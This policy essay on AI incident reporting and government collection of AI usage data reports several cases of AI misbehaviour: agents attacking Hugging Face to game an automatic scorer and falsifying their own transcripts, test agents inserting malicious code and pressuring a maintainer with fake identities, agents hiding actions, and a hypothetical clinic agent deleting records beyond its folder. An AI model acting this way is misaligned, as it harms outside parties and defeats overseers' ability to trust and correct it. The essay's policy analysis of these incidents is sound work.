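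### How aviation separates learning from punishment

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. No other aircraft is nearby, nobody is hurt, and perhaps nobody else notices. If pilots could report such mistakes only to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalise them, the pilot would have good reason to keep quiet. The FAA might then never learn that two instructions on that route sound alike over the radio.

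A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which cannot punish pilots, instead of to the FAA. The FAA promises not to use the report in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA gives up very little by promising this, because it can still open a case if it learns of the mistake from another source, and without the promise the pilot would probably not have reported it.

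Aviation also has channels for other people and purposes, including these:

| Channel | Who reports | Who receives the report | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Employees | NASA | Published safety information |
| Aviation Safety Action Program | Employees | FAA, in partnership with unions | Sharing, audit or regulatory action |
| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | Companies | FAA | Audit |
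| FAA hotline | The public | FAA | Sharing, audit or regulatory action |
| Accident reporting | Companies | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Investigation and public disclosure |

The NTSB investigates accidents but, like NASA, cannot punish anyone. It lets outside experts and the companies involved take part. Wei and Heim think companies cooperate partly because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

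Copying NASA's role in aviation is not enough to make a reporting system succeed. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential system on the same model, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it didn't work. In aviation, the FAA had involved the industry early in designing its system, and NASA regularly sends safety warnings back to the people who fly and maintain aircraft.

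For incident reporting, AI may be more like rail than aviation. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and their staff have almost no unions to help run a reporting scheme. Anonymity is also harder to provide, because only a few companies could have run a cyber evaluation with an unreleased model, whereas thousands of pilots could have misheard an instruction.

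The aviation reporting model probably suits individual employees better than companies. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If there had been an equivalent of NASA's system, a member of that team could have described the problem to a neutral body without accusing a manager.

### Which institution should receive reports about AI?

The EU chose a regulator, the AI Office. Under the AI Act, the office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It has more legal power than any of the American offices to check a developer's report against the model.

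The disadvantage of reporting to a regulator is that companies are likely to tell it as little as they can. Wei and Heim describe how, when NHTSA's rules did not make clear which documents car manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers gave misleading answers and denied that defects existed or affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problems NHTSA had identified. Regulators may also prefer not to invite reports if a long list of incidents would make them look bad.

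California chose an emergency agency, which suits incidents that need an urgent response. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does similar work, taking calls about chemical spills, rail accidents and other emergencies and forwarding each one to the responsible agencies.

SB 53 does not provide for a technical investigation after Cal OES receives a report. Cal OES also may not be able to tell whether an absence of reports means that there were no reportable incidents or that companies failed to report them. At the August hearing on the Hugging Face breach, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local.

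A third option is a public body without regulatory powers. Bills in Congress have proposed voluntary reporting through NIST. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, for a national incident database. One of the nonprofit's directors argued that companies could find root causes more easily if they saw several similar incidents. The Federation of American Scientists also wants a federal system, so that agencies can recognise patterns and respond with warnings or new rules. Such a body might earn more trust than a regulator, but it could not force a developer to hand over logs.

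Developers can also share information through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Cybersecurity has had similar centres for years. In such a forum, engineers can speak quickly and in technical detail with people who understand the problem. But the clinic and its patients would be excluded, and competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

Lee Dixon and Frase propose combining several reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, organisations and professionals could report others voluntarily, and members of the public would have their own form. One federal authority would set minimum requirements, which other agencies could adapt to their fields. Lee Dixon and Frase want these shared requirements because US states adopted a standard list of serious medical events in different ways, making it difficult to build a national dataset.

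Dividing reports between bodies also fits the aviation evidence. The AI Office or a state agency could receive the compulsory reports, while a non-regulatory body received near misses and reports from employees. The main risk is that each office sees only some of the information about an incident and assumes that another is dealing with it, so one office would need to be responsible for linking the reports.

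### What the UK has done

The UK has built up some of the expertise without creating a reporting system. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, called the absence of incident reporting a "concerning gap" in the country's regulatory plans. UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents* lists its three proposals:

- The government should start with incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by extending an existing transparency standard for the public sector.
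- It should ask regulators and outside experts where the most worrying gaps are.
- The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology should build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

This sequence is sensible because a department can require its own staff to report without new legislation. But incidents in public services would reveal little about what happens inside a developer's laboratory.

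The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) learns some of this from testing. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that AISI had found many vulnerabilities that developers fixed before release, and that it shared its findings with departments (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). However, testing was still voluntary for developers in August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

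The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen the UK's rules for essential services. It was still before the House of Commons in May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The bill would not require anyone to share incident intelligence with AISI, according to written evidence to Parliament that criticised this omission.

AISI has also had an incident in its own tests, when agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI published details about a week later (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*), much faster than most of the companies' disclosures that year. But if AISI became the UK's official investigator, someone else would have to investigate incidents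 in AISI's own tests.

### Who should be able to report?

Most people complain to whoever supplied the product. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A public government web form would therefore miss most complaints about AI unless application providers passed on the serious ones.

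Companies need a way to receive these complaints too. Some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and existing forms do not always include a question about what happened. China requires providers of generative AI to set up complaint portals and tell users how long a response will take.

Outside researchers should also be able to report, because they found the OpenAI agents' posts on DSEwiki and alleged the attack on RubyGems. They can show what happened on a public website, but they usually cannot see which model was responsible. An authority could give them an incident number and ask the likely developer to check its logs. It would also need to filter the reports, because a public form will attract many complaints about poor answers or billing.

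In October 2026, Matias and Zhang of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab argued in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's RAISE Act leaves out too many of the people and systems involved. They point to open-weight models, whose developers cannot observe what happens on other people's machines. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers had shown that such models could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between devices) that could adapt its strategy as it spread. By early 2026, there were also hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

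Matias and Zhang would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, rather than by the computing power used to train the model. They would also extend reporting across the supply chain and make it less burdensome. The Toronto experiment is good evidence that such worms are a hazard, though it does not show how often criminals use them. More importantly, under a state law that relies on frontier developers, officials would have nobody to ask about such a worm.

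Mandatory reporting would be better limited at first to businesses that run agents with access to money, patient records or other companies' systems, and to the hosts that serve open-weight models, because requiring reports from everybody who downloads a model would be impractical. Everyone else could report voluntarily. In the clinic case, the software firm would then have its own duty to report, even if the model fell below the frontier threshold.

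### What should happen after a report arrives?

Suppose an official receives the first notice about the clinic's deleted records on 15 March 2027. The official would first ask whether patients were still taking wrong doses, then pass the case to both a health authority and technical investigators. The case would need both because the health authority can contact patients but probably cannot test the model.

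The investigators would then need to work out what the agent did and why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes are not sufficient for this, and that structured information such as users' prompts would help. Investigators should also be careful about inferring a model's aims from one bad action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post on investigating models, notes that researchers have found benign explanations for most of the published cases they examined closely. The coding model may have misread a folder's name.

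Correcting the problem would involve both companies. The software firm can withdraw the agent's permission to delete records immediately, while the developer may need weeks to retrain the model. Someone then has to check that the correction worked. In the earlier example, the agent reached outside the named folder in 4 of 1,000 trials and received 50 such requests a week. Without any correction, it would still have about a 45% chance of going four weeks without a wrong command:

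(1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

A month without new reports would therefore be weak evidence that the correction worked. If the developer repeated its 1,000-trial test on the corrected model and the error rate had not changed, the chance of seeing no wrong commands would be less than 2%. Investigators should ask for this test before closing the case.

Officials should warn other firms using the same model before the final report on 14 May. They could send a short warning as soon as investigators suspected the permission and confirmation settings, noting that the cause was still uncertain. If officials waited for the report, those firms might run the same settings for another 60 days.

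Publication can come later, when investigators are more certain. The public report should explain the failure and the correction without identifying the patient. Under the state laws, an annual summary might mention only one "loss of control" incident, which would not help another clinic check its software.

### OpenAI's terms for its outside investigators

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach, working at OpenAI's offices. They started on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

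OpenAI gave them substantial access, including more than 1,000 full transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. It had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, for six days on site in all, and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

This changed the public account of the attack, which OpenAI had first described as an attempt to steal test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command.

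But OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June through 13 July. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned corrections. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards had been. These limits ruled out asking why the warning signs in May did not reach anyone who would stop the tests, which may be the most useful question for preventing another attack.

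OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed the investigators to publish only 30 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they noted. They accepted no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

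Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about another pressure. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* showed some independence, because its investigators published findings that embarrassed their host and disclosed the terms they worked under. A commenter on the forum version therefore went too far in objecting that such a report could not be called independent "in any sense". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, made a more precise criticism, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Although readers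 can allow for a disclosed redaction, they cannot learn anything from records that nobody outside OpenAI examined.

Elected officials have asked some of the missing questions. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September. Such inquiries can examine managers' decisions, but they do not give the public a technical investigator with regular access to the models.

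### The case for an independent investigation board

In 2024, Lee Dixon and Frase proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, and Arnold and Llerena also argued for one after the Hugging Face breach. Both pairs model the agency on the NTSB. In the version Common Dreams describes, investigators could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR.

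With these powers, a board could have covered the events of May and interviewed the managers who restarted the tests. It also would not have depended on OpenAI to invite it back, which would have removed the pressure that Wijk and colleagues describe. A board would still need good working relations with developers to understand their systems.

METR's own proposal shows how much access a full investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to:

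- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- read complete transcripts;
- interview staff;
- search the training data for similar incidents.

They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that all this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

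One objection is that developers would have to reveal their most valuable secrets to officials. Arnold and Llerena would protect some information by law and limit each investigation to the incident that triggered it. This seems a reasonable exchange, provided that the developer does not decide what counts as part of the incident. In the OpenAI case, for example, the company chose dates that excluded the events of May, even though they were part of the cause.

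A board could also have too many cases. METR's May 2026 report documented 44 incidents in which agents from four major developers acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agent hid what it had done. A small agency could not fully investigate every incident, and most would not need it. Congress could limit full investigations to cases in which an agent damaged an outside system, escaped containment for several days or hid evidence from its developer. The board could study the rest as a group.

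In the United States, the most difficult problem is getting developers to act on an investigation's findings. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but regulators such as the FAA and NHTSA can turn its recommendations into rules. No federal AI regulator has comparable authority over developers. An AI investigation board's public reports would still inform customers, insurers, courts and legislators, but a developer could ignore its advice. In Europe the AI Office could act on a board's findings, so separating investigation from enforcement might work better there.

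Investigators would also need better methods. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Wijk and colleagues had so many transcripts that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Legal powers would not solve either problem, but a permanent board could at least develop methods between incidents.

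Private auditors could do some of the work, but a developer that pays its auditor may influence the findings. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the audit industry remained independent of developers, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Public funding would address this influence more directly.

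### Would safe harbours encourage companies to report?

Individuals and companies often say they did not report because of legal uncertainty and fear of liability. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report could not be obtained for use in a lawsuit. But these physicians were predicting their own behavior, and the poor uptake on the railways suggests that legal protection alone may achieve less than the survey implies.

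A badly designed safe harbour would let a company report its own misconduct and then use the report to protect itself from legal action. A narrower one would stop officials from using the report itself as evidence but leave the underlying facts open to investigation. Hugging Face could still use its own server logs to sue OpenAI, for example, and an attorney general could still demand OpenAI's records.

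Exceptions also need careful wording. Some US states exempted encrypted data from breach notifications, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

For AI, a safe harbour could cover near misses that were reported promptly, if the developer preserved the evidence. It could exclude deliberate wrongdoing and damage to outsiders, much as aviation safe harbours exclude crimes and accidents. OpenAI could then have reported its agents' messages and internet access in May with little legal risk, but the safe harbour would not have covered the attack in July.

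Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records. A safe harbour should therefore come with a duty to keep logs. Otherwise, a developer could report a near miss and delete the evidence needed to understand it. Employees who report to a neutral body need separate protection, because a safe harbour for the company would not stop a manager from punishing them.

### Sharing reports between governments

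All three state laws let officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but California's and Illinois's do not clearly cover sharing them with another state. This matters most when an outsider files the report, because they may send it to only one state.

Some states have more restrictive rules for assessments of internal use. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because these assessments may contain the information most relevant to national security. A summary of such an assessment might describe a model that deceived its developer but caused no reportable incident. State officials may lack the expertise to judge the summary, and the federal agencies best placed to respond might never see it.

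Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in other countries with which they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Arnold and Llerena recommend using this provision to share selected information with the United States. They also want the EU to work more closely with AISI, but AISI is not a regulator, so the countries may need to name a different recipient or negotiate another route.

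In the nuclear industry, the International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one. Each country can then filter its reports and pass on those with lessons for others. This avoids sending every minor fault to every government, though it depends on national officials recognising which faults matter elsewhere.

Governments could also agree on a short warning that needs less protection than the full report. In the clinic case, it would give the model version, say that the agent had deleted files outside the folder it was told to clear, and advise firms to withdraw permission to delete live records. It would contain no patient data and little of use to a competitor.

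## What usage data should governments collect, and how?

Total use is probably the first number a government should ask chatbot developers for. Developers now publish detailed studies of what people do with their chatbots, but mostly as percentages and rankings. If 10% of a chatbot's conversations concern health, a health ministry cannot tell whether that means ten thousand conversations a day or ten million. Total use is also one of the easiest numbers to supply, because companies that run models count what they process to bill for it.

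### Which data points would help?

Stein and colleagues proposed a list of data points in 2024, most of them with a precedent elsewhere. These are the ones that concern use:

| Data point | Who usually holds it | What it could inform | Drawback | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total users and volume | Hosts | Where to direct research | Coarse; a survey may be enough | EU rules for online platforms depend on user numbers |
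| Use by sector | Hosts | Whether a critical sector relies too heavily on one model | Shows rivals where the market gaps are | US Census Bureau's business survey |
| Use by region | Hosts | Comparing local economies with local AI use | Same as for sectors | Regional data behind digital inclusion strategies |
| Downtime | Hosts | Limiting harm from outages | Competition already rewards reliability | UK financial regulator tracks payment firms' uptime |
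| Intended use | Application providers | Which uses regulators should tackle first | Commercially sensitive | US monitoring of how people use drugs |
| Degree of tool use | Application providers | How far systems can act alone | The choice of tools may be proprietary | None |
| Anonymised chats, with consent | Application providers | Research on flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy; people who consent may be unusual | UK statistics office receives anonymised payment data |
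| Declined requests and closed accounts | Whoever runs the filters | The scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | Rewards companies for detecting less; may inform attackers | EU reports on content moderation |

Governments could also use total volume to decide which AI models face stricter rules. The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest rules for platforms with more than 45 million active users in the EU. A similar test for AI would cover a very popular model that falls below the computing thresholds in the AI Act and the state laws.

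Use by sector is hard to measure because a host knows the industry of the customer that pays it, which may not be the sector where the model is used. In the hypothetical clinic case, that customer is a software firm, so the host would file thousands of requests about patients' medication under "software". The firm would have to report its own customers' sectors to correct this.

Sorting requests by task avoids that problem but can misrepresent who is using AI. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) examined more than 800,000 messages from US users and found that 43.5% of those that matched a specific occupation concerned a task from an occupation other than the user's. A salesperson who explores customer data with ChatGPT, for example, would be counted as an analyst. Officials therefore need to decide whether they want to know who uses AI or what work it does, because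 one set of categories will not capture both.

Misuse figures need the most care. If a developer closes twice as many accounts for misuse this quarter as last quarter, it may have twice as many abusers, twice as many users or a better filter. Governments should also ask how many conversations its filters screened and when those filters changed, because the number of closed accounts means very little without that information.

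### Six ways of getting the data

Official surveys are the only method that also reaches businesses that do not use AI. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks, originally asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used a chatbot only for its internal paperwork could truthfully answer no. When the Bureau broadened the question to any business function in late 2025, the reported rate rose from about 10% to about 17%, an increase about as large as the EU's over a year. Respondents also cannot report what they do not know, such as which model their accounting software runs on.

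Voluntary agreements are quick to set up. Payment companies already send the UK's Office for National Statistics regular totals, and Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could extend their existing testing agreements with developers to cover usage data. However, the companies with the least to hide will probably send the most data, and any company can stop sending it.

Compulsory requests solve that problem. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 already lets the statistics office require businesses to answer its surveys. But it is difficult to know what to ask, and a company with good lawyers will give little away if the question is vague. That is a reason to start with a few simple totals and add questions once officials have learned from the first returns.

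Users can also donate their own data. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations over twelve months. Researchers can collect donated data without a developer's permission and choose their own questions. But people who agree to share their chats may be less concerned about privacy than other users, and they may chat differently once they know someone is watching.

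The two remaining methods are developers' own publications and independent measurement from public sources. They supply most of what is known at present.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) draws on a continuous sample of conversations with Claude, whereas each earlier edition used a single week. Use varies with the calendar. Personal conversations rose from around 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A government that requested only one week of data could easily get an unrepresentative sample.

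The report also measures how much people delegate. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 exchanges in Anthropic's chat products but one human prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. These figures roughly indicate how often people check a model's work during a task.

Anthropic linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to their survey answers, which is the kind of link between use and effects that Stein and colleagues want governments to make. In the survey, 10% of respondents thought they would probably lose their jobs within a year. But the respondents were far from typical. Only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

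Usage data also show only what people do often, which may not be what matters to them. In November, Anthropic published a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis was the most common activity, at 33.7% of sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated having ideas and gathering data as more important to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

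In February, OpenAI (2026) launched Signals, a regular series with quarterly data on users' ages, their countries and the purpose of their messages. It added country-by-country figures in August, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) added data on 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries in October. Writing fell from 34% of requests in July 2024 to 21% in the latest release, according to Rijo (2026). Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%, and only 4.6% of requests are for help with coding.

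Many programmers have moved to agents, so that last figure does not mean they are giving up on AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes a similar shift in coding, from the company's chat product to automated use by other software. The types of use that carry the most risk are moving out of the products whose use developers describe most fully.

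Outsiders cannot easily check these figures. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says in Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate it." Her project, the AI Observatory, collects and analyses real conversations to provide such a source.

Anthropic has partly addressed this criticism. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations and were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. But Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers and sent the researchers only the totals.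 They never saw a conversation, so they still had to trust the company's sample and software.

The Rutgers panel is more independent. Its researchers analysed 3.4 million conversations and found that health was the most common subject. They also report that users asked ChatGPT for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations. A regulator worried about over-reliance would want this figure, but developers have no obvious reason to publish it.

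### Counting agent tools from outside

The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government can learn a lot about AI use without asking developers for data. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), the institute's Merlin Stein, who is also the lead author of the list of data points, examined 177,436 tools published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool is a function that lets an agent do something outside itself, such as search a database, edit a file or send money. Most of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard, and sit in public repositories where anyone can read their descriptions.

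Stein used a language model to sort the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something. Action tools' share of use, weighted by downloads, rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools supported work of medium importance, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing quickly. The UK's financial authorities took part in a trial that tracked these tools.

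The method can also give early warning. An unofficial tool that connected agents to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one and eight months before OpenAI did. If an unofficial tool for bank accounts appeared similarly early, a regulator who saw it would have some time to prepare.

Downloads are a weak substitute for use, however, because someone may download a tool once and run it many times or never. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers (the packages that contain the tools) to download figures, and the count omits tools that companies host remotely or copy privately. The count also overrepresents programmers. Technology tools made up 90% of downloads, but 80% of uses on Smithery, a registry that records actual use.

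His comparison with other studies shows that the answer depends heavily on where usage is measured. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations on Claude.ai, 52% of direct business use of Claude, 58% of the text that passed through the model marketplace OpenRouter, and 92% of tool downloads. All four figures can be correct because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Who or what is missing |
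|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research pilot | About 250,000 conversations per group, April–May 2026 | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
| Anthropic's linked survey | About 9,700 people | People with fewer than five sessions in the period |
| OpenAI's Signals | Messages from individual accounts | Organisations' accounts, declared under-18s, people who opted out of training |
| Rutgers University | 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults | People unwilling to share their chats; users outside the United States |
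| Stein | 177,436 public tools, with downloads for 42,498 | Private tools, remote servers, cached copies |

### What the EU's Code asks developers to monitor

The EU calls this activity *post-market monitoring*. Developers that signed the Code of Practice have promised to monitor their models after release and to use what they learn to judge whether the risks are still acceptable. They must gather information about a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects. If they also sell products built on the model, they must monitor it there too.

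The Code leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer but suggests several, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, searches of software repositories and forums for signs of misuse, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Signatories must also give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe.

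The Code does not require a standard set of usage statistics, so one developer might comply by reporting its volume by sector and another by describing what it had read on social media. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model and update it, in most cases every six months for their most capable models. The Office could ask for a one-page table of usage totals with each update, which would take developers little work and give the Office comparable figures.

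### Summarising conversations that nobody reads

Total volume requires no access to anyone's chats, but intended use does. Anthropic and OpenAI both have software do the reading. Anthropic's tool is called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, and its method is the better documented of the two. A government could ask developers to run something similar and submit only the results. The process has six steps:

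1. **Draw a random sample.** The developer leaves out customers whose contracts or settings rule this out.
2. **Remove identifiers.** OpenAI strips personal details from the messages before it classifies them. Anthropic keeps them out of the descriptions that its tool produces.
3. **Classify.** A language model answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as "what task is the user working on?" Software adds up the multiple-choice answers.
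4. **Cluster.** The software turns each open-ended answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called *k*-means then divides them into groups around central points, and the model writes a title and description for each group.
5. **Suppress small groups.** The software drops or merges any group with too few people or conversations.
6. **Check or blur the results.** Anthropic's staff review the descriptions before outsiders see them. OpenAI adds random noise to its statistics.

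Suppose a nurse asks about the dose of a drug for a named patient. The model might record this as "checks a medication dose", leaving out the patient's name and the dose. The software might then group this record with 4,000 similar ones under the title "Questions about prescription drugs".

OpenAI's noise follows a method called *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what is published. If *D* and *D*′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's records, and *M* is the calculation with its noise, then for every possible set of results *S*:

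Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection but needs more noise. If each person can add at most one to a count, a common version of the method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published count would typically be wrong by about 10. That error hardly matters in a count of 50,000 people who asked about tax, but it would hide whether five people or none had asked about a rare disease.

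### What can still leak

For the pilot, Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a test by privacy researchers at Imperial College London. Anthropic gave them the descriptions it planned to release, $1,000 of Claude credit and two weeks to identify somebody. They didn't identify any user, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description included distinctive phrases from the project's text. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

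Subtraction can recover a number that the software has suppressed. If a table covers 100 conversations and shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, the remaining conversation must have high frustration. This harms nobody by itself, but it could if an outsider already knew who was in the group.

The minimum safe size of a group depends on the subject. Anthropic gives the example of narrowing a group to twenty real people, which is a minor problem if they all like swimming but a serious one if they have all asked how to end a relationship. A single minimum for every topic will be too strict for some statistics and too lax for others.

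A regulator would want the same figures every quarter, and comparing releases could expose information about a single organisation. If one new hospital joined a small category in spring, for example, anyone could subtract the winter total from the spring total and estimate what the hospital had done. Governments would need to check each release against all the earlier ones. Anthropic's pilot mostly avoided this risk because each of its studies used a separate sample from a short period.

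The Imperial test also covered only the published results. The original conversations stay on the developer's servers, where a thief could still find them.

### How classification goes wrong

A language model asked about a conversation will usually give an answer, even when the conversation doesn't contain one. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of asking about each user's attitude to running. The model might record that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes exercise. Similarly, a model asked what Claude did wrong will find a fault in every conversation unless it can answer "nothing". Its instructions also encourage it to name harmful behaviour clearly, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice".

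In an early check that covered only topics, about 3% of conversations did not fit the description of their group. Nobody validated questions about users' emotions or the model's conduct, which are the ones a safety regulator would care about most. During the pilot, Anthropic withdrew all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

Small error rates can also ruin estimates of rare events. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations involve an attempt to plan a cyberattack. A classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

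950 + 9,990 = 10,940 flagged conversations

The developer would report a rate of 1.09% when the true rate was 0.1%, and more than nine in ten of the flagged conversations would be innocent. Officials can correct the estimate if they know both error rates:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.01094 − 0.01) ÷ (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001

Governments should therefore require the error rates along with the results. To measure them, a person has to read some conversations and decide which answers were right. Anthropic's partners tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there failed on the real data. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. A better test would be a few thousand recent chats that volunteers let researchers read.

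Even careful readers disagree about how to classify AI use. Fourteen experts checked samples of Stein's tools and agreed with the model's choice of subject area 78% of the time, but their agreement with one another was only fair after allowing for chance. Results also depend on the rule for deciding which conversations count. Health is the main subject of 10% of the conversations in the Rutgers data, but the share rises to 22% when the researchers include emotional support and conversations that concern health but have another main subject. A ministry that quoted either figure without explaining the rule could mislead people.

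### Use that nobody can count

The largest gap in usage data is open-weight models run on private machines. No company receives the prompts, so there is no one a government can require to report them. A government can count downloads, but one download may lead to no use or to a thousand copies. It can also survey people, but criminals will not answer. Neither method would reveal much about what the models did. Cloud companies that host open-weight models do have records, so any requirement to report usage data should apply to hosts regardless of who developed the model.

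When a reseller buys access to a model and sells it on, the developer sees one large customer instead of thousands of small ones, and may not know what country those customers are in. The same request could also appear in the records of the application provider, the reseller, the host and the developer. If all four reported it, the national total would count it four times. Counting requests only at the host would avoid this, since each request normally runs on one host's machines. One instruction from a person to an agent can lead to hundreds of requests, so governments should collect the number of users and the amount of text processed as well as the number of requests.

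Some business customers forbid the host or developer to keep their prompts. Their use is largely absent from the studies above, and it probably includes much of the work in banks, hospitals and law firms. The host still has billing records that show how much text each customer processed and with which model, even if it deleted the content within seconds. Officials could get the volume from the host and ask the customers about the purpose.

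### Surveillance and trade secrets

Critics can reasonably call usage monitoring surveillance, because a system that summarises chats for statisticians could later search them for the police. Defenders usually reply, correctly, that developers already run software over conversations to detect misuse, and that producing statistics does not let anyone else read them. But a government that receives the statistics may start to decide what the software looks for.

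Dividing the work between institutions would offer better protection. Laws generally stop statistical offices from passing individual returns to enforcement agencies. If such an office collected the data and could request only totals above a minimum size, a minister would need a new law to get a list of people who had asked about abortion or protests. The office could still collect most of the data points in the table, but not chat logs, which are better left to researchers who have the users' consent.

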